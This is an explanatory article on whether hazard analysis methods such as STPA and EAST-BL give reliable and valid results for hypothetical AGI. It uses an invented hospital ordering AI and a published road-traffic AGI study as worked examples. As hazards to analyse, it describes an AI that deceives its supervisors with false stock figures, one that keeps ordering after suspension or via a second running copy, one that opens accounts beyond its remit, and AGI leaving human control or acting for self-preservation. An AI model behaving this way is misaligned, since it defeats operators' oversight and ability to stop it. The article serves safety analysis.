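# How reliable is systematic hazard analysis of hypothetical future AI systems

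## What reliability and validity mean for a hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is a family of methods for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Analysts take a description of the system, such as a map of its tasks or a diagram of who controls what, and work through a fixed set of questions about it to list what could go wrong. The transport and nuclear power industries and the military have long used these methods, and hospitals adopted them later. Researchers have since applied them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could do most of the cognitive tasks people can do.

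A hazard analysis of a hypothetical AI system can produce several hundred entries, and its readers have to decide how to respond to each, such as whether to pay for safeguards. They can't check the entries against the system because it doesn't exist yet, and a wrong entry looks much like a right one. How far they should rely on the list depends on its reliability, meaning whether repeating the analysis would give the same result, and its validity, meaning whether the listed hazards are the ones the system would really have.

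### Hazards, risks and what an analyst hands over

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of international standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which here means any state or event that could lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For example, "the system loses contact with its operators" is a hazard, and it becomes a risk once someone assigns it a likelihood and a severity. Many studies call the hazards they list "risks" without assigning either, but this usually makes no difference.

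Two teams that define "hazard" differently can produce different lists of hazards even when they agree about the system itself. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), which teaches the method of that name (STPA), defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions around the system, and it counts a failed mission as a loss.

Analysts carry out a prospective analysis before any accident, to predict what could go wrong. A retrospective analysis starts from incident reports, complaints or investigations, so only a prospective analysis is possible for a system that has never run.

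A hazard analysis usually produces a list of hazards, ratings of how likely and how severe each one is, and some recommended controls. Any of these can be poor while the others are good. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in which Shebl and colleagues had two groups apply the same method to the same hospital care process. The groups mapped the process in similar ways, but their lists shared only a few risks, and they rated the severity of those shared risks differently.

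Aven and Heide (2009) point out in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* that the meanings of "reliability" and "validity" depend on whether the analyst works with relative frequencies or takes a Bayesian approach, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. Nobody has frequencies for AGI, so a rating of "unlikely" can only express somebody's belief. ISO/IEC also warn that a measure against one risk may create another that is just as intolerable, so controls can go wrong even when the hazard list and the ratings are sound.

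Still, the list of hazards matters most, because nobody rates or controls a hazard that is not on it. ISO/IEC define "safe" as being "protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", so a claim that a system is safe does not cover hazards that nobody recognised.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

A single experiment can measure both forms of reliability, intra-rater and inter-rater. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners analysed the same fatal collision between an automated Uber vehicle and a pedestrian twice, four weeks apart. Intra-rater reliability is how closely each person's two analyses agree, and inter-rater reliability is how closely different people's analyses agree.

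Validity has more types than reliability because a hazard list can be compared with more things. The examples in the table are about an imaginary AI system that assigns ambulances to emergency calls.

| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-rater reliability | The same analyst gets the same result again | An analyst lists the hazards in March, starts afresh in April, and the two lists match |
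| Inter-rater reliability | Different analysts get the same result | Two analysts work alone from one description, and their lists match |
| Content validity | The analysis covers everything it should | The list deals with maintenance and software updates as well as normal running |
| Convergent validity | Different methods give the same result | Workshops using two different methods find the same hazards |
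| Concurrent validity | The list agrees with a reference that exists now | A trainee's list contains the hazards that a panel of experts found |
| Predictive validity | The list agrees with what happens later | The failures of the first two years in service were on the list |

Researchers do not use these terms consistently, and Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Evaluation of construct and criterion-referenced validity*, complain that this makes methods harder to test. For example, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020), where seven researchers give their separate views, the ergonomist Neville Stanton takes content validity to mean a method's credibility with its users. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* equates it with completeness, which is the sense used in the table. Both also recognise construct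 validity, which concerns the theory underneath a method. A validity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared.

Ideally, we would compare a hazard analysis's results with the true set of hazards, but nobody has that set. Potts and colleagues noted that a master list would be hard to find, since risks "can never be fully known". Safety should improve after a good analysis, but they noted that it would be hard to separate the effect of the analysis from everything else that changed. They settled for convergent validity, the extent to which different methods produce the same results, and ran two workshops on a clinic that manages patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group used HFMEA, which examines how each step of a process can fail, and the other used SWIFT, in which participants answer "what if" questions. Each workshop found fewer than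 half of the hazards that the other found.

Such a result is hard to interpret. The findings may differ simply because the two methods complement each other. Agreement would also have been hard to interpret, because both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks and could have missed the same hazards if the diagram left them out.

Decision-makers care most about predictive validity, but it cannot be established for an unbuilt system. In *Risk Analysis Foundations*, Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015) make the general point that missed warning signs are easy to identify in hindsight, but signs cannot be judged in advance against the outcomes of "events yet to occur".

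### Why a reliable list can still be wrong

Stanton and Young compare reliability and validity to rifle shooting in *What price ergonomics?* (1999). Reliability is how tightly the shots group, and validity is how close they land to the centre of the target. A rifle with a bent sight can be reliable without being valid, because its shots can group tightly but far from the centre.

They trained eight people in each of ten popular methods, had them predict how users would handle a radio-cassette machine, and checked the predictions against 30 people using one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, observation, which involves noting users' errors, scored 0.89 for reliability and −0.14 for validity. Its results were very repeatable, but their agreement with actual use was slightly negative. SHERPA, a technique for predicting human error and the nearest of the ten to a hazard analysis,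 scored 0.39 and 0.24. The study was small and the device simple, but the predictions could be proved wrong because the device existed.

Stanton and Young also hold that a method cannot be valid without being reliable. An example shows why, at least for somebody who has only one list. Suppose two analysts work alone on the same description, each lists 100 hazards, and 40 of these appear on both lists. That leaves 120 entries that only one analyst made. Each is either a real hazard that the other analyst missed or a false alarm. The two have therefore made at least 120 mistakes, an average of 60 each, whatever the system turns out to be like. If the lists had matched exactly, the minimum would be zero, but the true number could still be anything, because both analysts may have overlooked the same hazards.

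Some researchers don't see low agreement as a problem. In the 2020 article, Salmon reports that front-line staff, managers and regulators produce entirely different analyses of the same system, and that the combined result is far more comprehensive. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* replies that pooling collects false alarms as readily as true hazards. If most of the 120 unshared entries are real hazards, Salmon is right and the pooled list is much better than either original. If most are false alarms, pooling has made the 40 good entries harder to find. Readers often have only a single list, which is unreliable in either case.

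Read, another contributor, raises a deeper objection, drawing on the psychologist John Annett. Methods that measure something, such as workload or fatigue, should give repeatable numbers. Methods for understanding a complex system should be judged against the theory behind them, and it may be inappropriate to hold them to the standard of a measuring instrument. That seems fair for a map of how an organisation works, but less convincing for a hazard list, because its entries are true or false and somebody may spend money because of them.

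Stanton, who has pressed hardest for testing, concedes that high reliability may be undesirable when people use a method creatively, because it could narrow the range of possibilities they consider. He wants much higher reliability in large safety-critical projects with several analysts. Hazard analysis of AGI is hard to place in either category, because it is an exercise in imagination that people may want to use as a safety assessment.

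### Analysing a system that does not exist

In the 1990s, air traffic researchers had to study a system that did not yet exist. Under a proposal called "free flight", pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods asked what intervening would demand of a controller. Free flight differed so much from current practice that findings about existing controllers did not apply. Waiting for a more detailed design would have produced sounder results, but too late to influence the design much.

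So they asked working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to handle invented incidents under the rules of the future system. They argue that the validity of such work has to come from the participants' expertise and from how well the invented problems represent the future system's weak points. They chose events like radio failure and turbulence, which could disrupt air traffic control in any period. The equivalent events for AGI are much less obvious, and an analyst who already knew the system's weak points would have little need for the analysis.

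*Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) defines the problem as designing technology for a field of work that does not yet exist. It takes four difficulties from an earlier paper by Woods and Dekker. There are many versions of the future, so two analysts may list the hazards of different systems. Each version is vague about how things would work in practice, so analysts have to fill the gaps. A version may have no basis in research, or may even contradict it. Its advocates also tend to be overconfident that the consequences they predict, and no others, will follow.

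The new system also changes the setting that the analyst had in view. Hoffman (2005) argues that new technology generally alters the context of practice, possibly for the worse, even when its designers have fitted it carefully to its users. One of Miller and Feigh's examples is electronic medical records, which lengthened data entry, overloaded clinicians with information and got in the way of face-to-face conversation with patients. An analyst who had assessed the software against the clinic's existing practices would have relied on conditions that the software was about to change.

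How much this matters depends on how much of the new system is familiar. Miller and Feigh worked on a future version of an existing system, NASA's support for astronauts on spacewalks. Decades of institutional experience limit how far that work can change, and physics fixes some constraints in advance, such as the minutes a message takes to travel between Earth and Mars. The analyst can also check a list against past missions.

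They distinguish this from building a first-of-a-kind system. If the designers of such a system use parts of known types, engineers have records of how each part fails and must conjecture only how the parts will behave together. An AGI's abilities are themselves conjecture. The analyst decides, when writing the description, whether the system can deceive its operators or copy itself to other computers, and many of the hazards follow from that decision. Aven and colleagues stress that the results of any risk assessment are judgements conditional on the analysts' background knowledge, including their assumptions, and that the decision-maker should treat this knowledge as a possible source of risk. Nearly everything in the description of an imagined AGI is such an assumption.

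Reliability can still be measured when the system does not exist yet, because measuring it takes only some analysts and a description of the system. The resulting figure shows how consistently people read the description. It does not measure how well the description fits the system that somebody eventually builds.

### The demand for tests

The call to test such methods came from human factors and ergonomics, the discipline that studies how people interact with the other parts of a system. In 1998 Stanton and Young, in *Is utility in the mind of the beholder*, surveyed practitioners about the methods they used and any evidence that those methods were reliable and valid. In their 1999 article with the radio-cassette machine, they wrote that practitioners' methods had become so entrenched that their validity was "simply assumed and seldom tested".

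They also estimate what the omission costs. A method's net return is the gain a perfect method would bring, multiplied by the actual method's validity, minus the costs. With $500,000 to gain from choosing a good design and $100,000 in costs, the best method they tested (validity 0.769) returns $284,500, while one with a validity of 0.078 loses $61,000.

Stanton (2016), in *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, reviewed the methods books published since then and found very little change. Baber and Young (2021), in *Making ergonomics accountable*, observe that occupational psychologists routinely expect a selection test to have acceptable reliability, but that this expectation is "still somewhat alien" to ergonomists. The gap also exists outside ergonomics. Several industries use quantitative risk analysis, which estimates the chance and size of accidents,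 in design and licensing, but Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, found comparatively little research on whether it is valid. In 2023, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* identified only three earlier studies that had assessed the stability and accuracy of accident analysis methods based on systems thinking, as STPA is.

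Part of the explanation is how much work a proper test takes. Salmon says it requires enough participants with the same training, who will often have to do a long analysis twice, and then a panel of experts or a gold-standard analysis to score them against. His team took well over six months to analyse the data from one recent study. Testing a method on AGI would require all of this too, and the experts who wrote the gold standard would never have seen the system either.

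## How the main methods turn a system description into a list of hazards

Each of the six methods in this section combines a description of the system, usually a diagram, with a rule that turns parts of the description into questions. The analysts answer the questions and add any answer that describes something harmful to the hazard list. The diagrams show who controls what in STPA, what information passes between tasks and between agents in EAST-BL, and the steps of a process in HFMEA.

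The example in this section is an invented hospital where an AI agent ("the AI") orders medicines. The AI reads the stock records and drafts an order, a pharmacist approves or rejects the draft, and the AI places approved orders with a wholesaler. If the wholesaler can't supply something, it tells the AI, which passes this on to the pharmacist with the next draft. The pharmacist can suspend the AI at any time. The system has three tasks (drafting, reviewing and placing an order) and three agents (the AI, the pharmacist and the wholesaler), because these methods count people, organisations and machines as agents.

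### STPA

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Analysts first ask stakeholders which losses they want to prevent. They then write down the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system, such as "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". "Brake failure" doesn't qualify, because it describes a component and is only a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this stage, since a longer list makes it harder to see what is missing. For the hospital, suppose the losses are harm to a patient and wasted money. The hazards are that the hospital runs out of a medicine a patient needs, and that it holds more of a medicine than it can use before the expiry date.

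The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram that places controllers above the things they control. Arrows pointing down are commands, which STPA calls control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. In the hospital, the pharmacist is above the AI, and the AI is above the wholesaler. The pharmacist has two control actions, approving a draft and suspending the AI, and the AI has one, placing an order. It is debatable whether a customer really controls a wholesaler, but Leveson and Thomas say that mislabelling an arrow usually matters little, because in the last step the analyst still examines arrows wrongly labelled as feedback.

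In the third step the analysts take each control action and ask whether it could lead to a hazard in four cases:

- the controller does not give it
- the controller gives it
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long

Three control actions and four cases make twelve prompts. The last case applies only to actions that have a duration, which rules out approving and ordering and leaves ten prompts.

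| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approves a draft | The pharmacist leaves a draft waiting while a medicine on it runs out | The pharmacist approves a draft with ten times the amount needed | The pharmacist approves an urgent order after the wholesaler's daily deadline | Does not apply |
| Pharmacist suspends the AI | The pharmacist leaves the AI running while it repeats the same order | The pharmacist suspends the AI when a vital medicine is nearly out of stock | The pharmacist suspends the AI after the faulty orders have gone out | The AI stays suspended over a long weekend and stocks run down |
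| AI places an order | The AI does not place an approved order for a medicine that is running out | The AI places an order that the pharmacist rejected as too large | The AI places an oversized order before the pharmacist has reviewed it | Does not apply |

In STPA, these entries are unsafe control actions, and "hazard" refers only to the two states they lead to. Under the broader definition given earlier, the entries are hazards too.

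The rule supplies the twelve cells, but the analyst has to think of what goes in them. A command is unsafe only in some contexts, and the rule doesn't specify which contexts to consider. The entry "The pharmacist approves a draft with ten times the amount needed" could as easily have been about a draft based on last month's stock records. A cell can hold several entries or none. The diagram also depends on small decisions that are easy to miss. Suspension has a duration here, so the fourth case applies and leads the analyst to the long weekend. Leveson and Thomas treat switching off an aircraft's brake computer as a momentary command, to which the fourth case does not apply. An analyst who treated suspension that way would find the long weekend only by also drawing a "resume" command, which the pharmacist could give too late.

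In the fourth step, the analysts explain how the entries could come about. They write loss scenarios, which describe why a controller would act unsafely and how a correct command could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for unsafe action. The controller may break down, its way of making decisions may be flawed, another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction, or its picture of what it controls may be wrong. For example, the AI may place an order before the pharmacist has reviewed it because its software treats an hour's silence as approval, or because it matched yesterday's approval to today's draft. A correct command could fail to take effect if the pharmacist suspends the AI but a second copy keeps running.

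This step leaves the most to judgement, because it has no fixed number of prompts and some of the handbook's lists of causes end in "Etc." Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### EAST-BL

Stanton and Harvey (2017), in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, instead treat an accident as the result of information failing to reach the agent or task that needed it. In 1987, for example, nobody on the bridge of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise learned that the bow doors were open, and the ship left harbour and capsized.

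The analysts draw three networks. The task network links related tasks, the social network links agents that exchange information, and the information network contains the items of information themselves. The analysts combine the three to see which items each link should carry. Then they "break" every link in the task and social networks, one item at a time, and ask what would happen if that item did not get through. They don't break links in the information network because, they reason, information fails only when an agent or task fails to use it or pass it on.

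Stanton and Harvey tried this on a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles attacking a frigate. Using official documents and interviews with one expert, they built networks with seven agents and 19 links between them, ten tasks and 12 links between them, and 25 items of information. These produced 137 risks. Eight came from the link between the duty holder, who is personally accountable for the risk to life, and the pilot, because the duty holder passes eight items of information to the pilot. One was that pilots would not know the procedure for reporting incidents. Reading entries together was also useful. For example, the navy had raised the minimum flying height to protect the pilots, but a jet at that height is a poor imitation of a missile, so the frigate's crew gets worse training and faces more risk in a real attack.

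The hospital has three task links and four social links. They carry five kinds of information: stock levels, order contents, approvals, suspensions and shortages at the wholesaler.

| Link | Information it carries | Prompts | One of the resulting hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting to reviewing | Stock levels, order contents, shortages | 3 | The pharmacist reviews a draft without knowing what is in stock |
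| Reviewing to placing | Approval | 1 | An approved order never goes out |
| Placing to drafting | Order contents, shortages | 2 | The AI drafts an order for medicines that are already on their way |
| AI to pharmacist | Stock levels, order contents, shortages | 3 | The pharmacist hears of a shortage too late to find a substitute |
| Pharmacist to AI | Approval, suspension | 2 | The AI keeps ordering because the suspension never reached it |
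| AI to wholesaler | Order contents | 1 | The wholesaler doesn't know what to deliver |
| Wholesaler to AI | Shortages | 1 | The AI counts on a delivery that isn't coming |

That makes 13 prompts, but the number depends on how finely the analyst divides the information. Splitting "order contents" into medicine, strength and quantity would raise it to 21 without any change to the hospital. The length of a list is therefore weak evidence of how thorough an analysis was. This applies to comparisons such as *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022), which reports that STPA identified more risks than EAST-BL or Net-HARMS.

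Analysts also have to decide which tasks are related. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023) applies EAST-BL to an imagined AGI that manages road traffic. It links two tasks if people would carry them out in sequence or together, if the outcome of one would influence the other, or if one would depend on the other being finished. An analyst who interpreted these criteria broadly would link almost any two tasks in a small system.

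The answers also leave room for interpretation. When Stanton and Harvey broke the item "altitude" between flying the jet and training the crew, they recorded the risk that the jet's altitude does not adequately simulate a missile attack. That entry describes a jet flying too high, whereas a literal answer would have described the item failing to arrive. Their entry is more useful, but another analyst might have given the literal answer.

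### Where the two lists differ

The STPA table has ten entries. The 13 EAST-BL prompts lead to about nine different hazards, because four of the social network prompts repeat questions from the task network. Only one hazard, an approved order that is never sent, is clearly on both lists. Others are related as cause and effect. For example, the EAST-BL list includes a pharmacist who can't see the stock levels, which makes it more likely that the pharmacist will approve ten times the amount needed, a hazard on the STPA list. Anyone measuring how far the lists agree has to decide whether to count such pairs as matches.

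Some of the differences come from the methods' rules. Only the STPA list includes the AI placing a rejected order. Every message in that case arrives, including the rejection, so no broken link leads to the hazard. The suspension that lasts too long is missing from the EAST-BL list for the same reason.

A more serious gap is that the EAST-BL rule, read literally, does not cover false information. If the AI tells the pharmacist that the hospital has 40 boxes of a medicine when it has four, the link works and the message arrives, so the analyst has no reason to record anything. STPA analysts do consider incorrect feedback, which is one of the standard causes in the fourth step. The gap matters for an imagined AGI because a common worry is that it would deceive the people supervising it.

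EAST-BL is better at identifying the risk that the AI orders medicines that are already on their way, because it prompts the analyst to consider this. An STPA analyst could identify the risk in the fourth step, as a reason why the AI might order too much, but would have to think of it without a prompt.

### WDA-BN and Net-HARMS

WDA-BN starts from an abstraction hierarchy, a diagram with the system's purposes at the top, its functions in the middle and its physical objects at the bottom. Lines connect each item, or node, to the ones it serves. For the hospital, the top might read "patients get the right medicines on time", the middle "check orders" and "keep track of stock", and the bottom "stock records" and "drug store". The analysts suppose that each node in turn fails or is missing, and follow the lines to see what else is affected. If "keep track of stock" fails, the orders will be wrong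 even if somebody checks them, because the checker relies on the same records.

An abstraction hierarchy contains no agents. *Pathways to Failure*, an exploratory study that used these diagrams to predict collisions at railway level crossings, presents this as a strength because it directs analysts to the relationships between components and away from blaming a person. But drawing the hierarchy takes skill. The defence researcher Naikar set out to make the procedure explicit for people who could not be apprenticed to an expert, and hoped this would also let researchers test it. A method learned by apprenticeship probably depends a lot on the individual analyst's judgement.

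*Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode, 2018) presents Net-HARMS, a method designed to find risks that arise when other risks interact. Analysts draw a network of tasks and go through it twice. On the first pass, they identify task risks by checking each task against a list of ways it could go wrong, such as being left out, done badly or done at the wrong time. On the second pass, they identify emergent risks by asking what new risk each task risk would create in the next linked task. For example, the AI might finish a draft late (a task risk), leaving the pharmacist five minutes before the wholesaler's deadline, so the pharmacist approves the order unread (an emergent risk).

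The number of prompts grows quickly on the second pass. If the list contains five ways for a task to go wrong, the hospital's three tasks give 15 prompts on the first pass. If each prompt yields a risk, each task leads to one other, and the analysts reuse the five categories, the second pass adds 75 more. Analysts of a large system will have to choose which combinations to pursue. EAST-BL has no such pass, and Stanton and Harvey left the effect of breaking several links at once to future research.

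### HFMEA and SWIFT

HFMEA and SWIFT are workshop methods, so their output depends on who takes part. When Potts and colleagues compared them on the warfarin clinic, each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and the same two facilitators led each group.

In HFMEA the team asks how each step could fail and why. In the hospital, the step "place the order" could fail because the AI orders the wrong strength of a medicine, perhaps because two products have similar names. The team then scores each failure for likelihood and severity. Potts and colleagues used five-point scales and a matrix that converted the two scores into a colour. A rare failure with a moderate effect was rated yellow, and a likely one with a catastrophic effect was rated red. They used a decision tree to decide whether to examine amber and red failures further. Of the 72 risks on the HFMEA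 list, 42 went forward. For an imagined AI system, work on a hazard can end because of one low guess at its likelihood, before anyone has looked into its causes.

At the step where the clinic obtains its list of patients, the facilitators of the SWIFT workshop asked "What if the patient list was not obtained", followed by questions about what would happen next. Working from the same diagram, the SWIFT group listed 16 risks for that step and the HFMEA group listed eight. SWIFT took two hours and HFMEA took six, but the organisers had fixed both times in advance. Potts and colleagues also found that the way a workshop drew the boundaries of the problem considerably influenced what it produced.

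### When every prompt has an answer

An analysis can be complete in procedure or in content. It is complete in procedure if the analysts have answered every prompt, which a reviewer can check by counting 10 filled cells in the STPA table or 13 answers in EAST-BL. It is complete in content if the list includes every hazard the system has, which a reviewer can't establish by counting.

A claim that a method is complete may be about its procedure rather than the hazards an analyst finds with it. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as "provably complete", and this seems right, because a control action can only be absent or present, and if it is present it can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But this proves only that every unsafe control action has a column to go in, whether or not the analyst has thought of it. Stanton and Harvey describe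 EAST-BL as a structured method for "identifying all of the risks" in a system, and in the same article write that "it is impossible to know whether an analysis has been exhaustive". The two statements are compatible only if the first is about procedure. Stanton and Harvey prefer to call a network "useful" rather than complete, a distinction they take from Baber and others.

Each rule also excludes some hazards, however carefully people apply it.

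| Method | What the rule does not lead to | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Control actions that are not in the model | The AI opens an account with a second wholesaler |
| EAST-BL | Links that nobody drew | The wholesaler has no way to warn the pharmacist about a contaminated batch |
| WDA-BN | Confusion about who does what | The pharmacist and the AI each leave a check to the other |
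| Net-HARMS | Interactions with tasks outside the network | Nurses borrow medicines from another ward, so the stock records are wrong |
| HFMEA | Failures outside the mapped steps | The pharmacist suspends the AI and nobody takes over the ordering |
| SWIFT | Anything that nobody in the room thinks to ask | Nobody asks what happens if the wholesaler goes bankrupt |

Leveson explains in *An STPA Primer* (2013) why there must be gaps like these. Every hazard analysis assumes something about how accidents happen, and that assumption determines which accidents people can foresee. Leveson is criticizing older techniques, which treat an accident as a chain of failures, and argues that STPA finds everything they find and more. But her point about assumptions also applies to STPA. It treats accidents as failures of control, and Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually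 capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. The diagram would therefore not show a water pipe above the drug store.

All the diagrams of the hospital could leave out other hospitals that use the same AI. Suppose 40 hospitals buy it. A rumour of a shortage reaches all of them, every copy orders extra at once, and the orders cause the shortage. An STPA analyst might think of this as a context in which placing an order is unsafe, and somebody in a SWIFT workshop might ask about it, but no prompt leads them to it because the diagrams show only one hospital.

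Analysts can redraw the diagram as they go. Leveson and Thomas say that an analysis can begin with an incomplete control structure, and that the later steps will help reveal missing commands and feedback. An unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards suggests that a hazard is missing from the list. In the fourth step, analysts also consider feedback that a controller needs but the design doesn't provide. If they ask why the pharmacist might leave a faulty AI running, they may notice that the pharmacist never hears from the wholesaler, and add the missing link. The table above therefore understates what STPA can find when analysts treat their first diagram as a draft.

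The reply works well for gaps next to something already in the diagram. It works less well for the 40 hospitals, since no agent in the diagram obviously lacks anything. It is also weaker when the system is imaginary. At a real hospital, someone can ask the pharmacy whether the wholesaler ever calls. Analysts who add a link to the diagram of an imagined AGI have nothing to check it against, and they may be changing the system when they think they are correcting the diagram.

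### Choosing a method for an imagined system

STPA has the advantage of being designed for early use. Leveson and Thomas say it is most efficient to start before detailed design decisions are made, and the analysis needs at least one controller, one control action and one thing to control. STPA is also a worst-case method, so it doesn't require failure rates, which nobody has for future AI systems. An arrow in the control structure means only that a command can be sent, not that it will be obeyed, so analysts have to consider an AI that receives an order to stop and carries on. However, the diagram starts with people above the AI, and whether they would stay in control is one of the main disputes about AGI.

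Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from other industries and chose ten that such companies could use. One of the ten is STPA, which they valued for its focus on controls but labelled "encouraged", the weakest of their three labels. They left out techniques that engineers originally developed to assess hardware reliability, the field that HFMEA's parent method comes from. HFMEA looks the hardest of the six methods to justify for an AGI, because it needs a map of the steps in a process and a rough idea of how often each one fails. It makes more sense when the AI would take over an existing process whose steps people already know, such as ordering medicines.

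EAST-BL requires little information. Stanton and Harvey built their networks from one expert's account, without recordings of anybody at work, which wouldn't exist for an imagined system. But the links in such a system have to be imagined too. In the road traffic study, the social network contained only the AGI's own links, so breaking them could not reveal a failure of communication between, for example, the government and drivers. Net-HARMS has a similar weakness because somebody has to invent the tasks and the connections between them. Its second pass is still a reason to use it if the main concern is how one failure would set off others.

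The argument for WDA-BN is that people can often say what they want from a system long before they know how it would work, so at least the top of the diagram doesn't have to be guesswork. The road traffic researchers used an abstraction hierarchy to invent their hypothetical AGI. *When tomorrow comes*, by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, applies WDA-BN together with EAST-BL to an imagined combat aircraft under AGI control.

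Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques in any given situation. Techniques that use the same diagram may all miss whatever it omits. SWIFT is useful because its questions don't have to come from a diagram. Before anyone draws the control structure or the networks, a team could hold a SWIFT session and ask questions about the system description, such as "What if there are 40 of these systems?" or "What if the operators stop paying attention?" The session would take an afternoon, and the answers could change the diagrams the other methods use.

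## Describing an AGI system that does not exist and listing its risks

Because no AGI exists yet, analysts have to describe a hypothetical one before they can apply these methods. Eight researchers, most of them specialists in human factors, have done this twice. They first described a combat aircraft and then MILTON, a system that manages the roads of an Australian state. This section starts with MILTON because the published account of it is detailed enough to trace individual hazards to their origins.

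### What earlier lists of AGI risks left out

Six of the eight began by reviewing what other people had written. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases for peer-reviewed journal articles on the subject and ended up with 16. Eight were philosophical discussions. Most of the rest used some kind of modelling, two assessed existing standards and laws, and one was a survey. The review sorts their risks into six categories:

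- an AGI removes itself from human control
- people give an AGI unsafe goals, or it develops them
- a race to build the first AGI leads to an unsafe one
- an AGI has poor ethics, morals or values
- existing laws and risk management can't cope with AGI
- an AGI threatens humanity's existence

Only three of the 16 articles specified what the AGI would do, one of which asked people about AGI in 12 occupations, including translator, surgeon and truck driver. The other 13 articles discussed AGI in general. McLean and colleagues point out that most risk assessment methods need at least some description of a system's tasks and goals. They conclude that the missing descriptions cast doubt on whether the listed risks are valid and complete.

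The review excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where much of the writing on AGI appears. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects published classifications of AI risks, and its *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the review's categories as the repository's eighth framework. Anyone who checks a new hazard list against the repository is therefore partly checking it against the 16 articles in the review.

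### Inventing MILTON

To supply the missing detail, *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* describes MILTON, a system owned by a state government in about 2050. The team chose that date to match forecasts of when AGI would arrive. MILTON controls autonomous vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems. Its vehicles share the roads with ordinary drivers, because the team assumed that older vehicles would still be in use. Its goals are to make the roads safe, efficient, and environmentally and economically sustainable. A group of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

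The team invented these details in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which of today's road transport functions an AGI could take over. In the other two, they drew an abstraction hierarchy, starting with MILTON's goals and then asking what people, machines and infrastructure it would need. They worked from a diagram of who controls what in Australia's present road system and their own experience of road safety research. Much of the result is therefore the existing road system with an AGI in charge. This makes the description more believable, but it also makes the list of risks depend on today's roads. Far more cars would have human drivers if AGI arrived in 2030, and perhaps none would if it arrived in 2090.

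Six of the authors then met for two days to draw the networks that EAST-BL requires. They settled on five high-level tasks (covering 37 sub-tasks), 33 actors and 41 pieces of information. The actors include cyclists, insurers, the police and phone apps. The information includes traffic status and MILTON's "imagination", meaning the courses of action it simulates. The other two authors reviewed the networks, and the group revised them until everyone agreed.

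One analyst broke the links and a second reviewed the result. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and the other authors then reviewed and revised the analysis. These steps probably improved the list, but they removed the evidence of how much the analysts had disagreed. The article doesn't report how many entries the reviewers added, removed or changed.

### The 363 entries

Breaking links between tasks gave 141 risks, and breaking links between actors gave 222. The team labelled each risk with the goals it threatened and added new labels where no goal fitted. A risk could have several labels, so the totals in the table add up to more than 363.

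| Label | Task entries | Social entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of the list is about poor roads. A typical safety entry is that MILTON doesn't tell drivers of semi-autonomous cars about road conditions, so they plan unsafe trips. Very little of the list is about MILTON turning against its owners. Loss of control accounts for about 6% of the entries and self-preservation for less than 1%. These percentages show only how often the analysts reached a given consequence, not how likely or serious it is, because the team did not rate the entries.

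The team also recorded whether each risk would hinder learning or improvement in MILTON, in the road system or in both. The article presents the effect on MILTON's learning as a core finding. But the three counts add up to 362 of the 363 entries, so the label hardly distinguishes the entries. EAST-BL analysts consider what happens when information goes missing, and almost any missing information leaves less to learn from. An EAST-BL analysis of any system that learns would probably have produced the same finding.

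### Which links the team broke

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* states that its social network included only interactions between MILTON and other actors, but it reports too many links for that to be true. With 33 actors, MILTON could have at most 64 one-way links, 32 in each direction, and the article reports 546.

Its scores for individual actors explain most of the difference. MILTON sends information to 59% of the other actors and receives it from 37%, which comes to about 31 links. The other 515 links must be between actors other than MILTON. The police, for example, send information to 81% of the other actors, or about 26, and at most one of those is MILTON.

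The team most likely drew a full network, calculated its statistics, and then broke only MILTON's links. Every social entry printed in the article has MILTON at one end. Breaking all 546 links would also have produced at least 546 prompts, but the list has only 222 entries. If those came from MILTON's 31 links, that is about seven per link, close to the task network's rate of about nine.

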